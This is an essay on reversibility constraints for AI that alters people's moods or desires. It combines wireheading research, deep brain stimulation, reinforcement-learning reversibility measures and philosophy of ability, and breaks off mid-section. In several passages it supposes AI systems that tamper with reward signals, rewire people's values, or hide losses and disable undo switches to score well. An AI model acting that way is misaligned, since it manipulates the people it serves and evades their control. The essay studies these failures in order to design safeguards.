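# Being able to undo a change and wanting to undo it

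## What does it mean to say that a change to a person can be undone?

A change to a person's mood, desires or character is reversible, in the ordinary sense, if she can get back to how she was before. Doctors use the word when they compare treatments that act on the brain. Reversibility also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system built to make people happy can either improve the things they are happy or unhappy about or alter the people themselves. Altering the people may well be easier, and it would look less alarming if every alteration were reversible. But calling a change reversible can mean either that a way back exists or that the person would actually take it. A change that removes her wish to return can be reversible in the first sense but not in the second.

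The extreme case is wireheading, which means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly, cut off from the things the person cared about. The term goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. As *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts, rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. Some kept pressing a button until they died of hunger or thirst, according to AISafety.info's introductory article *What is wireheading*. AI researchers often use the word for an AI that tampers with its own reward signal, so that its score rises without the task being done. They also use it for an AI that does something similar to humans, such as one that is told to make people happy and might pump them full of heroin (AISafety.info's example).

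The glossary on the discussion site LessWrong defines wireheading narrowly as electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centre, and broadly as any method that maximizes a good feeling while failing to deliver what we value. The broad definition is more useful here because the electrode itself is not what troubles people. By that definition, a pill that left a patient blissful and indifferent to everything would wirehead her, but an electrode that lifted her depression and let her return to her life would not.

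### From "make us happy" to a rule about undoing

This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value such as happiness, and so needs a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) repeats his example of how such a goal can go wrong, in which the AI makes us happy by putting electrodes in our brains.

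In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider a system designed to maximize pleasure. If its designers define pleasure as some neuroscientists do, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, a powerful enough system could apply the maximum gloss to every sensation. It could also rebuild our brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying immobile on the ground, gets all of it. Designing the system to satisfy desires instead does not solve the problem. One person's desires are often incoherent, and they conflict with other people's, so a world that satisfies them all is hard or impossible to build. It would be easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Nobody would then want to be changed back, because everyone would have what they want.

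Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, found the same flaw in his own 2001 proposal to reward AI for signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He conceded that such a system might alter humans so that they express more happiness, which he counted as a form of wireheading. An AI that scores a future by the values a person will have then can raise the score by changing her values, so he proposed scoring it by the values she has now, which removes that incentive. But Hibbard notes that people's values develop, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve our old ones. He therefore has the AI relearn human values at intervals. The AI still has no incentive to tamper with them, but whatever values people have at the next update become the new standard, whether they changed for good or bad reasons.

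*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) notes that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better. To keep an AI from shifting preferences in undesirable ways, someone would have to say which kinds of change are legitimate, which is hard to settle in advance.

A reversibility constraint forbids an AI to make changes to people that cannot be undone. The AI may alter a mood or a desire only if it also supplies an undo option, a specific means such as an off switch or a second treatment that returns the person to her baseline, the state she was in before the change. This seems to remove the need for a list of good changes, because a person who gets a bad one can go back. Such rules may soon have practical uses. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group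 that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It also warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize, and says users should keep the authority to decide what the system pursues. A working undo option seems to be part of that authority.

The closest published proposal is probably that of Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, though they do not call it a reversibility constraint. They treat a person's preferences as a state, θ, that shifts as she interacts with an AI, and they restrict the AI's policy, the rule that says what it does in each situation. One restriction compares her expected preferences at each time t under the AI's policy π with those she would have had under some reference policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

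d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ δ

Here d is a measure of distance and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. A separate budget limits the sum of the gaps. It also counts against a policy if the person, judging by her preferences at the end, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. Kanwal and Tran also want the AI to preserve her future options when it is unsure what she wants.

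This is close to a reversibility constraint, but it doesn't require that a change can be undone. The limit on distance restricts the size of a change, and a small change may be permanent while an enormous one may be easy to undo. The backward look is more worrying, because it counts a person's dissatisfaction against the AI only after the AI has altered her, so a change that leaves her content with it will pass.

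### Temporary changes and changes a person controls

Medical ethics has a more exact account of "reversible". Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, discusses deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors use it widely for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia. Its supporters often prefer it to lesioning, which destroys a small area of brain tissue, because they consider stimulation reversible. Critics answer that it can have lasting effects. Pugh thinks the claim of reversibility can be defended if it specifies which effects are reversible and in what sense.

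Suppose a person changes from state S1 to state S2. The change is permanent if the person stays in S2 from then on and cannot return to S1. Pugh calls a change that is not permanent reversible *simpliciter*, meaning without further qualification. A change is reversible in the "full-blooded" sense only if one can also control, at least to some extent, when and whether the person is in S1 or S2.

Pugh's example is the common cold. In a blog post on the same theme, he imagines lying in bed with a headache and a temperature while a friend brings water and paracetamol and tells him not to worry, because the effects of the cold are entirely reversible. The friend is right in the sense that colds pass. But if the patient asks the friend to reverse the effects now, the friend can only tell him to wait for his immune system. A cold is reversible *simpliciter* but not in the full-blooded sense, and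 the patient may sensibly lament that.

The weaker sense is too weak for a rule about AI. If an AI dulled someone's feelings and the feelings came back ten years later, at a time nobody chose, she would have had no way to get them back sooner. Such a rule should require at least technical reversibility, which means that a way back to the earlier state exists and would work if someone used it. If the person herself controls whether it is used, she has full-blooded reversibility in Pugh's sense.

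The ability to undo a change can lapse over time. Pugh cites work by Ruge and colleagues on patients who had received stimulation for a movement disorder for more than four and a half years. Some of the benefit persisted after the stimulation stopped, possibly because the brain had reorganized itself. An earlier study of patients treated for only six months had found no comparable persistence. Pugh is not much troubled by this, because the lasting effect is beneficial and patients have years in which to stop. But a less welcome change could become lasting in the same way, so a reversibility constraint would have to specify how long it must remain possible to undo the change.

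Pugh values control mainly because it supports the patient's autonomy. The patient can find out what the treatment does to her and then decide whether to continue. If a possible side effect occurs, she can act on her preference to avoid it. She can also try a state that nobody could have described to her beforehand, without committing to it permanently.

She can have S1 back if she wants it, but the definition doesn't imply that she ever will want it. Pugh comes close to this problem when he notes that a treatment may change the values a patient uses to decide, especially in psychiatry, where changing how she evaluates things may be the aim. His main case, a man who had to choose between mania and immobility, avoids the problem only because the man could decide with the current off. A patient who decides with the current on uses whatever values the treatment has left her with, so she may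 never think of returning to S1 even if she has complete control over whether S1 or S2 obtains.

A change is practically reversible if the person, as she is after the change, would in fact be moved to undo it. What she would have said beforehand does not settle this. Both kinds of reversibility come in degrees and can be quantified, but a plain yes or no for each is enough to show how a change can have one without the other.

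### A path back and a wish to go back

Whether someone has a path back and whether she wishes to take it are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | She wishes to go back | She does not wish to go back |
|---|---|---|
| An undo option is on offer | Brain stimulation has an unwelcome side effect, and the patient stops the current | A stimulator controls a man's tremor, and he leaves the off switch alone |
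| No undo option is on offer | A woman wants her contraceptive implant out, and no clinician will remove it | A lesion operation has worked, and the patient is glad of it |

*Sparking Recovery with Brain "Pacemakers"*, an article in Scientific American, describes a video of a patient in his mid-fifties who holds something like a remote control and says mildly that he will turn himself off now. He presses a button that switches off the device, and his right arm begins to shake and then to flap violently. He can return to his untreated state very quickly, but apart from the demonstration he presumably has no reason to.

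The lesion patient cannot have the change undone, but she may be no worse off for that. Pugh points out that the permanent benefit of a successful lesion would be better for the patient's wellbeing than an equal benefit from stimulation, since she has no device to maintain. A reversibility constraint would forbid an AI from giving her that benefit, which is a real drawback of the rule.

Contraceptive implants and intrauterine devices are designed to be removable, but a woman who wants hers removed may not be able to get it done. *Postpartum Intrauterine Device Removal and Access to Removal* (2025) followed women in Tanzania, Sri Lanka and Nepal who had received an intrauterine device after giving birth. By 18 months, 1,199 of them had sought removal. Of these, 21 percent reported that a provider had put up a barrier, and 9 percent had not had the device removed. In *Community perspectives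 on family planning service quality among users and non-users* (2023), a woman in Burkina Faso said that clinics told her they lacked equipment or anaesthetic, and that she finally went to Mali to have her implant removed. In *Experiences of Accessing and Providing Contraceptive Implant Removal Services in Gaborone, Botswana* (2021), seven of the ten users interviewed had faced delays, often because nobody at their local clinic was trained to remove implants. Across these studies, delay was a more common complaint than outright failure to get the device removed.

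An implant that no clinician will remove is technically reversible in a loose sense, because removal is a known procedure that would work if someone carried it out. A rule meant to protect people needs a stricter sense, in which the person concerned must be able to have the change undone. Otherwise an AI could comply by building an off switch and refusing to let anyone use it.

Wireheading causes trouble in the top right corner of the table. If the AI gives each of Muehlhauser and Helm's contented people an off switch within easy reach, it satisfies a constraint that requires only technical reversibility. But nobody will press the switch, because the AI has made a wish-removing change, one that takes away the desire to reverse it. The obvious remedy is to require practical reversibility too, but wish-removing changes can be good as well as bad. For example, a treatment can be so good that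 no patient would ever want to go back.

### The cure and the numbing

Two invented cases make the difficulty clearer. In both, an AI alters the brain of a woman called Ana, and her mood rises from 3 to 8 out of 10. Each time, she gets an off switch that restores her baseline within a minute, but she no longer wants to go back.

In the cure, Ana's severe depression lifts, and she cares about her daughter and her work as she did before. In the numbing, she stops caring about them, and she does not mind.

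Pugh's distinction does not separate the cases, since Ana controls the switch in each, and both changes are technically but not practically reversible. Both also pass Kanwal and Tran's backward-looking test, because the later Ana has no complaint. Ceasing to care about one's daughter is a large shift in preferences, but recovery from severe depression can be one too, so a limit on distance tight enough to block the numbing might well block the cure. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's current course is harming her, as in addiction.

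My guess is that most people would still call the cure a good treatment and the numbing a terrible thing to do to someone, but I have no survey to support this. Muehlhauser and Helm also rest their case on intuition rather than a survey, citing an "intuitive negative reaction" to worlds of maximal pleasure. Some people would disagree. AISafety.info mentions pure hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter and would therefore consider an 8 equally good in either case. Anyone else has to explain why the numbing is worse, when Ana has the same switch in both cases and doesn't want to press it in either.

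## How can the two kinds of reversibility be measured?

Both kinds of reversibility can be expressed as the probability of returning to the baseline. A probability shows differences of degree that a yes or no would hide. For example, a switch that works nine times in ten is better than one that works once in ten, and a person who may well go back next year differs from one who almost certainly never will. The most useful definitions come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward.

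Researchers in this field describe an agent's situation with states, actions and policies. A state is a full description of how things stand at one moment. An action is something the agent can do that leads from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. For Ana, one state is "mood 3, cares about her daughter" and another is "mood 8, doesn't care". Pressing the switch is an action. Her policy could include "press the switch if my daughter stops mattering to me" or "leave the switch alone whatever happens".

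Suppose an AI has just changed someone, and let K be the number of steps she has in which to return. Then:

Technical reversibility(K) = max over π of Pr(return to baseline within K steps | π)

Practical reversibility(K) = Pr(return to baseline within K steps | π′)

Pr is probability, π is any policy the person could follow, and π′ is the policy she actually follows after the change. Because π′ is one of the policies she could follow, the practical score cannot exceed the technical score.

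π′ needs to be Ana's policy after the change, because an AI that changes a person's desires also changes her policy. When a robot drops a cup, by contrast, the state of the world changes but the robot's policy stays the same. Before the numbing, Ana would presumably have said that she would press the switch at once if she ever stopped caring about her daughter. Scoring the numbing by her old policy would therefore give a number near 1, even though she will almost certainly never undo it.

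It also matters that the policies are her own. A contraceptive implant that no clinician will remove therefore has a technical score near 0.

"Return to baseline" also has to allow some difference, because nobody goes back to exactly the state she was in. She is older, at least, and remembers what happened. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, counts a state as recoverable if the robot can get back to the range of states from which its task normally starts. Ana's baseline should likewise be a range of states, close enough to the old one in mood and in what she cares about.

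### The same distinction in research on machines

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) make almost exactly this distinction in *There Is No Turning Back*. Their "policy-dependent reversibility" is the probability that an agent following a given policy returns within K steps to the state in which it acted. Their "degree of reversibility within K steps" is the supremum (in effect, the highest value) of that probability over all policies.

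One of their examples comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. In the position they show, a player who pushes a box against a wall can still restore the starting position, but it takes at least 17 moves. The best-case score is therefore 0 if K is 10 and 1 if K is 20. A player who moved at random would almost never find the way back in 20 moves, so that player's policy-dependent score would be close to 0.

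Grinsztajn and colleagues mostly want to measure the best case. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the motive is to avoid actions that might break costly robots. All the methods described here were built for machines, and none measures a human wish. A robot's habits make it harder for its designer to find out what the physics allows, whereas Ana's habits are half of what we want to know about her.

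The team estimates reversibility by training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell which of two observations came first. If state A always comes before state B, there is probably no easy way from B back to A. But an agent might always visit A first out of habit, even if it could go back, so the team relies on agents that are still learning and behave somewhat randomly. They prove that if an agent takes every action with a probability above ρ in every state, the estimate is at least ρᴷ/2 times the best-case score, so a low enough estimate shows that there is no way back within K steps. The guarantee weakens quickly as ρ falls or K rises. When ρ is 0.1 and K is 3, the multiplier is only 0.0005. For a person who would never press the switch, ρ is 0, and her behaviour can't be used to tell whether the switch works.

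Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) met the same difficulty with broken vases in *Learning the Arrow of Time*. They train a program to assign each state a number that tends to rise as time passes, so states with more broken vases should get higher numbers. But if the training records came from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing pottery, broken vases would come first and whole ones later. Ideally they would average over all possible policies, but that is not feasible, so they use a random policy instead. This gives a third measure, in addition to the best case and a person's actual behaviour. It works well enough for vases but would work badly for Ana, because a random policy presses the switch equally often whether or not she still loves her daughter.

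Shaik and Venkataraman also object to inferring reversibility from the order of events. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, every observation is identical, so the record looks the same forwards and backwards. A classifier trained on such records cannot distinguish harmless rest from being permanently stuck. A diary of Ana's contented, unvarying days would be just as uninformative.

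Their remedy is a "reset oracle". It saves the exact state of the simulation, searches for a way back with recovery routines suited to the task, and then restores the saved state so that the search doesn't affect what follows. It labels a state irreversible only if the search fails. This tests technical reversibility, since it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned to do. Nobody can save and restore a person like that, but people can test an undo option, as the man who turned off his brain stimulator on video did.

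*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) measures something much closer to practical reversibility. Each time the agent acts, the program notes the state the agent was in and sets a deadline K steps later. It records a 1 if the agent returns to that state before the deadline and a 0 otherwise, and keeps a running average for each action in each state. If the agent's behaviour is stable and it visits the state often enough, the average converges to the probability that this agent actually returns before the deadline.

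They also gave their agents a rollback, which puts the agent back where it was. They tested both devices on two small grid games, one of which involves walking along a cliff edge. An ordinary agent fell off 2.2 times per game on average. Penalizing it for actions with low reversibility scores raised this slightly, to 2.4, while the rollback alone cut it to 0.004. In these games, only the rollback helped. But it runs automatically whenever a move turns out much worse than expected, so the agent never has to choose it, whereas Ana's switch does nothing unless she presses it.

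### Possible, guaranteed and affordable ways back

Research on automated planning, which looks for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, deals almost exclusively with whether a change can be undone. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, defines an action as reversible if some policy exists that would undo it. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is inclined to follow that policy.

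They separate two grades of reversibility for actions with uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if all its effects might be undone, and strongly reversible if a policy guarantees that they eventually will be. In their example, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and a broken window can't be mended in the example, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the person can first shut the door and then close the window without a draught, it is strongly reversible.

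Roughly, weak reversibility means a technical score above 0, and strong reversibility means a score of 1 with no time limit. Ana's switch is strongly reversible. A second treatment that might restore her or do further damage would be weakly reversible at best. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training robots to call a human when they are stuck, uses a standard close to the weak one, in which two states are connected if some policy has a non-zero chance of leading from one to the other. That standard may be adequate for a robot with a supervisor nearby, but it would be nearly useless as a safeguard for people, because a treatment that restored one patient in a million would satisfy it.

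A change that can always be undone may still be very costly to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that shops for a user. Returning a delivered item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for 1. Once it places the order, getting back to a full cart costs at least 3 if the item has not shipped (cancel, search, add again) and at least 12 if it has. The item may also go out of stock each time the agent tries to add it again, so the cost has no upper limit, although the agent will eventually succeed.

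Among 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, they found a guaranteed way to undo 383 with a limit on the worst-case cost. They found a guaranteed way to undo 506 more, but with no limit on the worst-case cost. They considered only a restricted set of ways to undo each action, so lower-cost ones may exist for some of the 506. They suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking an action if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable limit.

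A reversibility constraint could include a budget that limits how much a person must endure to return. If Ana could return only by going through two years of withdrawal, her technical score would be 1 with no budget and 0 with any humane one. It can also be difficult to check whether a way back exists at all. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend reversibility from single actions to general templates for actions and find that some of the resulting questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them in every case.

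### Ana's two scores

Suppose each step is a year and Ana has ten years. Her switch always works, so the policy "press it now" is certain to return her to baseline, and her technical score is 1.

For the practical score, suppose that the chance of her pressing the switch in any given year is 0.1 percent. This figure is invented, like all the figures for Ana. The chance that she presses it at least once in ten years is

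1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996

or about 1 percent. Shaik and Venkataraman use the same kind of product to work out how long a robot can avoid a trap when it runs a small risk at every step. With Ana, the rare event is a return instead of an accident.

The cure and the numbing each have a technical score of 1 and a practical score of about 1 percent, so a rule that set a minimum for one or both scores would either allow both changes or forbid both.

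Ana's practical score depends heavily on the time limit. It rises to about 5 percent over fifty years and would take nearly 700 years to reach 50 percent. With no limit it is 100 percent, because an event with any fixed yearly chance above zero eventually happens. A measure meant for people therefore has to use a period that is short compared with a lifetime.

Such a low rate would also be hard to check. If the true rate were 0.1 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of 1,000 people with the same change would press the switch in three years. A regulator could learn fairly quickly that people seldom go back, but would need a great deal of data to tell whether they ever do.

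### Four steps on the way back

A practical score of 1 percent doesn't explain why so few people would return. Leaving aside accidents and idle curiosity, a person goes back only if the path works, she notices that she has lost something, she minds the loss, and she acts on it. The practical score is then a product, in which each chance assumes that the earlier steps have gone through:

Pr(path works) × Pr(notices a loss) × Pr(minds it) × Pr(acts)

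Take a man whose treatment for anxiety has also dulled his enjoyment of music. The chances below, again invented, cover ten years.

| Step | Chance | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The path works | 0.95 | Clinicians refuse to help, or his brain adapts until switching off no longer restores the baseline |
| He notices a loss | 0.80 | The change comes on very slowly, or it blurs his memory of how music used to feel |
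| He minds it | 0.90 | The treatment also removes his interest in music |
| He acts | 0.70 | Switching off takes months of appointments, or the treatment saps his initiative |

The product is about 0.48, so he has roughly an even chance of going back. Cutting any one of the four numbers to a tenth of its value lowers the product to about 0.05. An AI that scored well by keeping him as he is could get nearly the same result by disabling the switch, hiding the loss, changing his tastes or adding paperwork. A rule about technical reversibility clearly forbids disabling the switch, and may also forbid the added paperwork if it includes a budget. It doesn't prevent the AI from hiding the loss or changing his tastes, because both leave the switch working.

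Regular reminders of what he used to enjoy would help him notice the loss, and a simpler procedure would help him undo the change. Neither would help much with someone who has noticed the loss and doesn't mind.

Ana's 1 percent can come about in different ways. In the numbing, she might have a 50 percent chance of noticing that her daughter no longer moves her, a 2.5 percent chance of minding if she notices, and an 80 percent chance of acting if she minds (1 × 0.5 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.01). In the cure, there is hardly any loss to notice, so she might have only a 1.25 percent chance of noticing one, but she would certainly mind it and would again have an 80 percent chance of acting (1 × 0.0125 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.01). Telling the cases apart would require measuring how she would respond if she did have a good reason to go back.

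The numbing also casts some doubt on the technical score. That score is 1 because the maximum covers every policy Ana could follow, including pressing the switch today, which nothing physically prevents her from doing. But if the numbing had reduced her chance of minding to 0, it would be less obvious that she could still press the switch for the sake of what she had lost.

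## Is a person who cannot come to want the undo still able to use it?

Suppose the numbing is complete, so that nothing that happened to her daughter or her work could make Ana want to go back. Her practical score is then close to 0, since only an accident or an odd incentive could lead her to press the switch. Her technical score is still 1 if she is able to press it, but 0 if she isn't.

### Able if she chose to

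Most philosophical theories of ability define it by what a person would do if she wished or tried to. The best known is the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* states as follows:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

"Chose to" would work as well as "tried to". The encyclopedia attributes the idea to David Hume, who thought that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this kind of liberty. The idea gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. A woman in a locked room can't leave, because she would fail if she tried. A woman who stays in an unlocked room because she is enjoying her book can leave, although she won't.

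If Ana tried to press the switch, she would press it and be back at her baseline within a minute. On the conditional analysis, she is therefore able to go back after either the cure or the numbing, even if the numbing is complete. Her ability to go back is then fully separate from her wish to, so no change to her desires can lower her technical score.

Keith Lehrer's "Cans without Ifs" (1968) gives a counterexample to the view that a person can do something as long as they would do it if they chose to. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to these, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, and so he is "utterly unable to touch one". Apparently, to be able to do something, a person must be able to choose it as well as carry it out.

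Ana's situation is similar, except that Lehrer's man has a strong motive against taking the sweet, while Ana has no motive for pressing the switch. She could dust it without reluctance. Having no motive to do something doesn't usually make people unable to do it. Hardly anyone wants to post a teaspoon through a neighbour's letterbox, but most people could. So the counterexample applies to Ana only if she could not come to have a motive, which we stipulate is true of the complete numbing.

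Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by replacing "tried to" with having desires and beliefs that would make the act reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't help, because the man with the aversion can't have the desire. Christopher Peacocke also tried to repair it, keeping the conditional but adding that it must be a close possibility that the person tries. The possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on the person not trying.

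Peacocke's addition would deny Ana the ability after the numbing, since anyone could safely rely on her leaving the switch alone. Unfortunately, it would also deny her the ability after the cure, because she is just as unlikely to try then. The encyclopedia has a different objection, in which the man's aversion to red sweets is a passing mood. He might easily have been in another mood and taken one, so his trying is a close possibility, but he still can't take one while the mood lasts. An AI could put Ana in the same position with a current that numbed her on most days and let her feel on a few. On the numb days she would be unable to go back, though over ten years she would need only one day without numbness to do it.

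### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Lehrer's man has something wrong with him, but healthy people also find that they can't will certain things. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was often to their credit. His example is Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, a commentary that applies the idea to addiction, repeats Frankfurt's point that neither logic nor causation stopped Luther from acting otherwise. Luther knew that in one sense he was able to do what he said he could not do. Frankfurt called this kind of constraint volitional necessity, and the actions it rules out unthinkable.

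In another of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she can't go through with it. She has the opportunity and believes she has good reason, but her love for the child prevents her.

The cured Ana may be in much the same position. Pressing the switch would bring back the depression that kept her from looking after her daughter, whom she loves, so she might well find pressing it unthinkable. The numb Ana would not, because she has no feelings about the matter. If being unable to will an act always meant being unable to do it, the cure could destroy technical reversibility at least as thoroughly as the numbing.

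Asking how each version of Ana feels wouldn't help us tell the two cases apart. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong summary of Frankfurt's essays, a person under volitional necessity does not typically feel that anything has overcome her will. Someone fighting an addiction may feel the struggle, but both versions of Ana would say they were leaving the switch alone because they wanted to.

A rule cannot treat every limit on what a person can come to want as damage. Frankfurt argued that our decisions would be arbitrary unless there were some things we could not help caring about. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this and argues that a person can form cares of her own without being bound in that way. But even if Frankfurt was wrong about what autonomy requires, people do become bound to things in ordinary life. *Autonomy and Options* quotes Joseph Raz's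 remark that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to abandon it. An AI that helped a man become a devoted father would make some things unthinkable for him, and few people would want to forbid that.

Frankfurt's own account of freedom doesn't show what is wrong with the numbing either. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he distinguished freedom of action from freedom of the will. A person has freedom of action if she would have acted differently had her desires been different. She has freedom of the will if she can bring her desires into line with those she wants to act on. The numb Ana seems to have both. She would press the switch if she wanted to, and she has no desire she would like to be rid of, because the numbing removed both her caring and her wish to care.

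Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, argues that accounts of freedom typically overlook the freedom to change what one cares about. He thinks emotions are central to determining what we value. If he is right, the complete numbing has removed the means by which Ana might have come to care about her daughter again, while the cure has left her those means, even if the thought of using the switch would horrify her.

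### Whether she would respond to a reason

Suppose Ana's daughter needs a kidney. Ana is the only match, and the surgeons can't operate on her while the device is running. The cured Ana would dread the return of her depression, but she would very probably press the switch. The numb Ana would fully understand the explanation but leave the switch alone. She lacks responsiveness, the capacity to notice a good reason to reverse a change and be moved by it.

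Several philosophers treat a capacity of this kind as central to human agency. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that led someone to act was responsive to reasons. They divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. Receptivity has to show an intelligible pattern, but the requirement for reactivity is much weaker. In at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same process must lead the person to do otherwise for that reason.

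That makes reactivity very easy to have. The numb Ana might press the switch if the device were burning her skin, or if someone offered her enough money. Alfred Mele raised this kind of objection using the example of a man whose agoraphobia keeps him from his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. His willingness to flee a fire doesn't show that he could have gone to the wedding, just as Ana's willingness to press the switch for money wouldn't show that she could press it for her daughter's sake. A test of responsiveness therefore has to use reasons connected with what the change took away.

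Fischer and Ravizza don't offer their account as a theory of ability. They think a person can be responsible for what she does even if she could not have done otherwise. Their test would show that the numb Ana lacks an important kind of control over whether she stays numb, but it would leave open whether she is able to press the switch.

Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin do connect the capacity with ability. In *Rational Capacities* (2003), Smith proposes to distinguish weak people, who could have resisted a desire, from compulsive people, who could not, by looking at how they would respond across a range of slightly different situations. The cured Ana would press the switch for the kidney, and probably also if the current were making her forget her daughter's childhood or wrecking her concentration at work. The numb Ana would not press it in any of these cases. By Smith's standard she resembles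 the compulsive person, although she feels no compulsion.

Vihvelin belongs to a group that critics call the new dispositionalists, who explain abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. She treats free will as a bundle of dispositions, including the disposition to form intentions in response to reasons. Someone who had lost that disposition would lack part of what it takes to choose. On Michael Fara's less demanding account, a person is able to do something if she is disposed to do it when she tries. Ana is disposed to press the switch when she tries, so Fara's definition seems to count her as able. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the new dispositionalism has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis, and Ana's case appears to be an example.

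A dispositionalist could also deny that the numbing has removed anything. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck, because the packing only masks its fragility. If Ana pressed the switch, her care for her daughter would return within a minute. Perhaps the current only masks her disposition to respond to her daughter, and she still has the ability. A dispositionalist could say the same about almost any change that a switch can undo, since the person must keep whatever it takes to become her old self again.

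*Abilities to do otherwise* argues against Vihvelin that an ability is partly defined by the circumstances in which we expect it to show. If those circumstances include the current, the numb Ana has lost her responsiveness. If they don't, she still has it, but only in the sense that she would respond if the current were off.

The second sense is of little use to Ana. Philosophers distinguish a general ability from a specific one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but isn't in a position to serve now. An undo option is supposed to put Ana in a position to go back now. Randolph Clarke made a related objection to the new dispositionalists. If something would stop me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I use my capacity.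 The current does this to Ana. She could remove it by pressing the switch, but it also keeps her from seeing any point in doing so.

### The contented slave

If a change that removes the wish to go back can make someone unable to go back, her freedom depends partly on her psychology. Isaiah Berlin gave a well-known reason to be wary of that idea. In a 1958 lecture, he described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later saw that, on this definition, a master could free a slave by making him content. The slave would still be unable to leave, but he would no longer want to, so nothing would prevent him from doing what he wanted. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, whether or not she wants to go through them.

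In *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, Pellegrino (2014) compares two communists in the 1970s, Vasilij and Rose. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with the Party about everything and feels no coercion. Rose lives in New York and spends her free time on propaganda for the same cause. They are equally happy, but Rose is freer because she could have lived in many other ways. Pellegrino doubts that freedom has any value of its own, but he doesn't dispute that Rose has more of it.

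If contentment can't make a slave free, it seems that it can't take away Ana's freedom to go back either, however little she wants to. But Berlin's argument doesn't quite prove this. Suppose a person is able to do something only if two conditions hold: she would succeed if she tried, and she could come to try. The contented slave fails the first condition whatever he wishes. Adding the second makes ability harder to have, so it can't make him free. One can therefore agree with Berlin about the slave and still hold that the complete numbing has made Ana unable to go back.

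Berlin's argument does count against calling Ana unfree merely because she doesn't want to press the switch. This is welcome, since otherwise the cure would make her unfree too. The second condition also implies that therapy can make someone freer by changing his mind, for instance by ridding Lehrer's man of his aversion. Most people would probably accept that.

Some of Berlin's successors, including Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that only other people can make someone unfree. They would say that a paraplegic is unable to climb a mountain but not unfree to climb it. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, answers that other people can also work through a person's psychology. If someone waves bags of cocaine under an addict's nose, the addict's craving is an obstacle that somebody else has put in his way. The numbing is a clearer case, because the indifference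 itself came from outside. Even a theorist who didn't count apathy Ana developed by herself as a limit on her freedom would have some reason to count apathy caused by an AI or the people who built it.

### Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom

Most measures of freedom treat an option as either available or not. Cote thinks that options come in degrees, and he defines how accessible an option is by a conditional probability:

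accessibility of x = Pr(person does x | person intends to do x)

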